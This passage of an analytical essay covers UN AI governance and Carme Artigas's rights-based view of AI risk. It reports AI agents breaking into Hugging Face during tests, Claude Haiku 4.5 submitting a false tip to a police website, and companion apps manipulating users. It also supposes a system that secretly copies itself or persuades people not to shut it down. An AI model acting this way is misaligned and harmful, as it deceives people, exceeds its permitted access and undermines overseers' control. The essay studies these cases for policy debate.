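The nuclear comparison fails on the details. Building a bomb takes rare materials, which states largely control, and large facilities that are hard to hide. In the body's view, companies as well as states hold AI's most powerful capabilities, and turning AI into a weapon would probably be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

The body named developments that could still justify an agency later: the prospect of AI that people cannot control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". But it warned that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. It therefore wanted the scientific panel to watch for these developments, which only works if governments can build an agency faster than the danger grows.

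### From the report to Geneva

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, by consensus on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report appeared. Artigas's Telos essay dates this to December, but the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI gives the September date in its own timeline. The essay also says the UN adopted the report's recommendations, which is too broad. The Compact proposed two new mechanisms, an independent scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue, according to Radiocable's *Regular la IA, el otro gran desafío que impulsa la ONU* (2026). The General Assembly formally set up both in August 2025. The panel supplies evidence, and governments use the dialogue to discuss how to respond.

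The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres opened it with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). In a preliminary report presented the same day, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do.

By September the panel had also examined an incident from that summer, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests at OpenAI. According to Radiocable, the panel warned that nobody can guarantee human control over increasingly autonomous systems. The advisory body had asked for quick reports on emerging dangers of this kind. The panel can describe such a failure to every government at once, but it cannot order a company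 to change anything.

### Do principles without enforcement matter?

Critics of the UN approach can cite the report's own admission that "compliance rests on voluntarism" and that remedies for harm are mostly absent. The report concludes from the history of nuclear controls that good norms are necessary but not sufficient. In December 2023, Bremmer and colleagues had gone further and wanted the international community to be able to police itself through "accountability and even enforcement action". Nine months later, the report left enforcement to a possible future agency.

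Committees of experts review how states comply with human-rights treaties, and judges in many countries can apply the treaties directly. But the treaties bind states, while companies build most advanced AI. A government must protect people against abuse by companies, so the treaties constrain a developer only if the government responsible for it chooses to act. For companies themselves, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI pointed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not binding. Spain's bioethics committee found the same gap, on a smaller scale, in the draft Charter of Digital Rights.

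A better reply is the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and failing a review damages a country's reputation. The advisory body cited it as proof that soft rules can work. But banks have strong reasons to avoid a country with a bad review, and a country that lets its police use unreliable face recognition does not yet face comparable consequences. The UN dialogue also has no such reviews.

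Artigas shares some of this doubt. The Telos essay welcomes the new institutions but warns of serious challenges in inclusion, representativeness and "real capacity for implementation". It also treats the US-China rivalry as a contest over data, energy and global standards, as well as computing power. The UN process does not yet meet Artigas's own test of enforceability.

The United States and China make enforcement even harder. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. China favours the UN as the main forum and in July 2025 proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but its support for the UN does not necessarily extend to outside scrutiny of its domestic surveillance. When the Council debated AI again in September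 2026, the two governments took opposing positions on its use and control, according to El Plural's *OpenAI y Anthropic, sobre los riesgos de la IA ante la ONU* (2026).

Their disagreement suggests a modest role for the UN. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article on the website of the Yale Journal of International Affairs, recommends that the UN apply its expertise to technical standards and ethics rather than a large research centre, because a few countries and companies hold most of the capabilities. Shared principles can still be useful in that role. Courts, regulators and campaigners in countries without an AI law can cite them, as Spain's equal-treatment law later cited the Charter of Digital Rights, although this falls far short of providing a remedy to someone wronged by an algorithm.

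UN officials now want more than principles. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations vie to shape* (2026). In November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework with credible, independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a critical moment for global AI governance. His successor will have to press governments for the framework.

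## What this approach makes of AI risk

Starting from rights affects which dangers the people overseeing AI look at first. In October 2026, at the Foro La Toja, a yearly gathering of politicians and business leaders in Galicia, Artigas told Esteban García that the great right under threat from AI is the freedom to form one's own opinion. Someone who ranked dangers by how many people they could kill, rather than by the rights they threaten, would be unlikely to start there.

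### The freedom to form an opinion

Article 19 of the Universal Declaration, which Artigas usually cites for free expression, also protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets governments restrict what people express, for instance to protect national security or someone's reputation, but not the opinions they hold. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, confirmed in *General Comment No. 34* (2011) that the right to hold an opinion allows no exceptions, even in an emergency.

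Governments can limit most rights if the limit is proportionate, and the AI Act contains many such compromises. Freedom of opinion is an exception, so if AI really interferes with people's opinions, no benefit to innovation can justify it.

Both texts protect *holding* opinions, though, whereas Artigas is concerned with *forming* them. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, had already argued in a 2018 report on AI that the right includes forming an opinion through one's own reasoning. This is sensible, because a right to hold opinions would protect little if somebody else could plant them. But newspapers, teachers and advertisers also shape opinions, and nobody thinks they are all violating an absolute right. The more kinds of influence the right covers, the harder it is to keep it absolute. It should probably cover only influence that people don't know about or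 that bypasses their reasoning.

Some AI influence does look like that. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. It only suggested how to continue the text and never argued with anyone. These participants wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey afterwards their own views had shifted the same way.

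Open argument by a chatbot is a harder case. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports on nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Participants could still read the arguments and reject them, so this kind of persuasion is closer to a dishonest politician's than to mind control. They had also agreed to the conversation, and most people outside an experiment would close the chat.

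The AI Act only partly addresses this danger. Its ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is likely, and a changed opinion may cause no harm that a regulator could identify. Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but this excludes a general chatbot whose maker has no such intention. The duties for listed systems have also not yet begun. The law Artigas helped negotiate therefore gives fairly weak protection to the right she now puts first.

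### Public debate, companions and brain data

Most of the other dangers Artigas names are closely related to this one. The Telos essay describes a "crisis of the narrative", in which citizens and traditional institutions lose the ability to set the terms of public debate. In Artigas's account, technical language now dominates discussion of questions that need political and ethical deliberation. For example, if a city discusses police face recognition only in terms of its error rate, the debate ends once the software is accurate, without anyone having asked whether the police should have it.

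Artigas connects this crisis to the power of technology companies. The worry is reasonable, because these companies choose what their systems show and how their chatbots answer. The case would be stronger with evidence that ordinary citizens had more control over public debate when a few broadcasters and newspapers ran it, but the essay gives none.

The essay then turns to AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. Artigas objects that they turn the basic needs for company, recognition and someone who understands into merchandise. Research partly supports this. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that when users said goodbye, popular companion apps tried to keep them talking in more than a third of cases, for example by making them feel guilty. But De Freitas and other colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*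 that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness about as well as talking to another person. A ban would take that relief away, so it would be better to target the manipulative design.

A companion also collects what people tell it. Artigas argues that when intimate conversations become training data, companies extract more than economic value, because they reach into the most private part of a person's life. Existing privacy law is quite strong. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration protects privacy, and the GDPR gives extra protection to data on health, sex life and political opinions. The practice is nonetheless growing where the law is weaker. In December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see, but at first left out the EU. Someone who confides in a machine may thus be giving a company the knowledge it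 needs to influence them, so the privacy problem also concerns the freedom to form an opinion.

Neurotechnology could go further and read signals from the brain. The essay groups it with quantum computing and synthetic biology as fields that still lack the ethical and legal frameworks they need. That is too pessimistic about neurotechnology. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of headsets that record brain activity, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one. The court relied on rights already in the constitution, including the recent amendment on brain activity. The ruling is a good example of what Artigas wants, because a court used existing rights to bind a company.

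All these cases involve a person whose mind or private life is at stake and a company that somebody could hold to account. Synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, is the exception. Many researchers who study catastrophic risk rank AI-assisted biological weapons among their top concerns, but the essay mentions synthetic biology only in passing.

### What "simulated" understanding implies

Artigas also holds, according to the Telos essay, that words like "think" and "learn" are metaphors borrowed from human beings, and that they hide how different AI systems are. A system can reproduce patterns of language with statistical precision, and give answers that simulate understanding, without having any experience or understanding what its words mean for a human life.

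The essay treats this distinction as legally important because it "defines the scope of our ethical obligations" and the protections that people need. If an AI companion feels nothing, it has no interests for the law to protect, and its apparent affection is a product feature. Its maker also can't pass responsibility to the machine. These conclusions fit the digital-humanist idea that people stay responsible for decisions.

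The argument combines the claim that these systems have no conscious experience with the claim that they only process patterns and do not understand. The two claims need different evidence. The first is widely held, but nobody can currently test it. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, give a reason to doubt the second. They trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Inside it they found a representation of the board, and when they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Finding patterns in text can evidently produce a working model of something outside the text. This result does not show whether the system has experiences.

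Neither claim implies that AI is safe. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it beats every human player. The danger of a system that can break into a computer depends on its skill, its access and its goal, in the limited sense in which a chess program has the goal of winning. Artigas does not say otherwise, but a reader could easily make the mistake of moving from "it only simulates understanding" to "it can only simulate a threat". With AI companions, good simulation if anything adds to the danger, because people trust something that seems to understand them.

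### The alarm of September 2026

The risk of human extinction from AI became front-page news in Spain and elsewhere in September 2026. Frisach (2026), in *La veritat que s'amaga darrere del pànic que hi ha últimament*, describes the panic at the time, which Artigas went on the Catalan television programme Cafè d'idees to explain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned over fears of AI "out of control" and, in Frisach's account, put the chance that it would end humanity at 10%. An OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several companies were asking for a halt.

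On the same day, Artigas published *La IA se ha caído de un guindo* (2026) in the Spanish newspaper elDiario. In Spanish, someone who has "fallen out of a cherry tree" is naive enough to be surprised by what everyone else knew. The title is ironic, because Artigas claims that the industry had known its own risks for years and had spent those years avoiding supervision.

Artigas's charge that the industry already knew about the risks implies that they are real. She rejects the idea that the companies have just made an alarming discovery, and her charge turns the dispute into one about responsibility, over who knew and who failed to act.

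The first half of the charge is easy to support. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence.

"Avoiding supervision" fairly describes much of the lobbying, but not every company at every moment. During negotiations over the AI Act, OpenAI told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, as Time reported in 2023. In 2024 the company opposed a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models. But Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and Anthropic endorsed California's later safety law, SB 53, before it passed.

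Artigas prefers that public authorities supervise AI, though not through a new world agency. Burleigh (2024) reported her opposition to such an agency in *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international*, two years before the September alarm. Artigas also insisted, in the interview with Esteban García, that not everything technically possible should be done. That principle could justify stopping a dangerous line of research as well as banning a product, but it doesn't specify which research to stop or what evidence would be enough to stop it.

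### When there is no victim yet

The main objection to ranking dangers by rights is that a rights claim normally needs a person whose right someone has breached and a party who had a duty not to breach it. Loss of control may provide neither until it is too late. An AI system that had secretly copied itself to outside computers would not yet have injured anyone. If it later did great harm, its maker might no longer be able to stop it, and a court can't order a machine to pay damages, even if courts still existed, which in the worst case they would not.

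The objection also applies to the ranking of dangers. If Coxon's 10% chance of extinction is right, the expected toll among the about eight billion people alive is 800 million deaths, far more than any plausible harm from persuasive chatbots. Violations of rights can't be summed like expected deaths, because a small chance of death for everyone is not obviously a breach of anybody's rights today. A defender can fairly answer that nobody knows how to calculate the 10%, but even a 0.1% chance would mean eight million expected deaths, so uncertainty about the number is not a good reason to rank the danger low.

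One reply appeals to the right to life. La diaria's *ONU alerta que la carrera por la IA pone en riesgo* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 Türk, the UN's human-rights chief, warned that AI's risks "are not hypothetical". He named the right to life first among those in danger, followed by food, privacy, health and security, and called for governments and companies to strengthen their controls urgently. An official whose whole mandate is human rights can therefore put deadly risks first, whereas Artigas puts opinion first, and the order depends partly on which right one starts from.

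The law on the right to life also goes further than the objection assumes. In *General Comment No. 36* (2018), the Human Rights Committee explained that states are responsible for protecting people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies, and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies.

European judges have moved in the same direction on climate change, another danger that affects everyone and lies partly in the future. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women, holding that Switzerland had done too little to cut emissions. Both sides can cite the ruling, because the court acted before the worst harm but refused to hear four individual members, none of whom qualified as a victim in her own right. The court also had decades of climate science to rely on, and there is no comparable body of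 evidence on loss of control.

Jurisdiction is a further problem for AI because most of the leading companies are American. When the United States ratified the covenant, it declared that its courts can't apply the main articles directly. The European court also has no authority over the United States. A Californian who feared an unsafe model therefore could not bring a case based on General Comment No. 36.

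The other reply is the AI Act, whose duties for the most capable models, such as testing and incident reporting, apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. The code of practice that helps companies comply, published in July 2025, names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the danger Artigas ranks first. It can also combine with loss of control, since a persuasive system could talk people out of shutting it down.

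This second reply is more practical, but it concedes that no right determines how powerful a model must be before these duties apply. Rights give a reason to care about loss of control, but engineers and regulators have to supply the rules. The objection therefore defeats an approach that relies on individual claims alone, which Artigas has never proposed. The Telos essay asks for institutions able to supervise. The objection still has some force against the order of priorities, because if a supervisor with a small staff began with opinion and privacy, it might reach loss of control last.

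### The false tip in Philadelphia

A small incident from July 2026 tests both sides. The analysis here applies their arguments independently and is not Artigas's own. Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

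Under a rights analysis, the responsible party is easy to identify, since Anthropic made the model and ran it, but the victim is harder to identify. If officers had believed the tip, they might have questioned an innocent person or neglected a better lead, and that person or the murdered person's family could have complained of a breach of their rights. Because the tip went to spam, nobody seems to have had grounds for such a complaint, so on a strict view of rights, little happened.

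On the loss-of-control view, the incident is worrying even though nobody got hurt, and the lack of harm is what makes it valuable as a warning. A model did something on a real police site that its maker had not intended, and the police did not hear about it for two months. A more capable system could do a lot of harm in that time.

The right to life adds little in this case, because one junk message did not foreseeably threaten anyone's life. The AI Act might not cover the incident either. Its reporting duty for the most capable models applies to *serious* incidents, such as deaths, major disruption or breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and a discarded tip in Pennsylvania is probably none of these. A duty to report near misses, like the one airlines have, would cover it even if no one had been harmed.

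Still, the rights view explains why a police website matters more than most, which people who take the other view can miss. A false message to detectives can put someone under suspicion of murder, while one sent to an online shop wastes a clerk's time. A company deciding which websites its models must never reach during tests would do well to consider whose rights each site affects.
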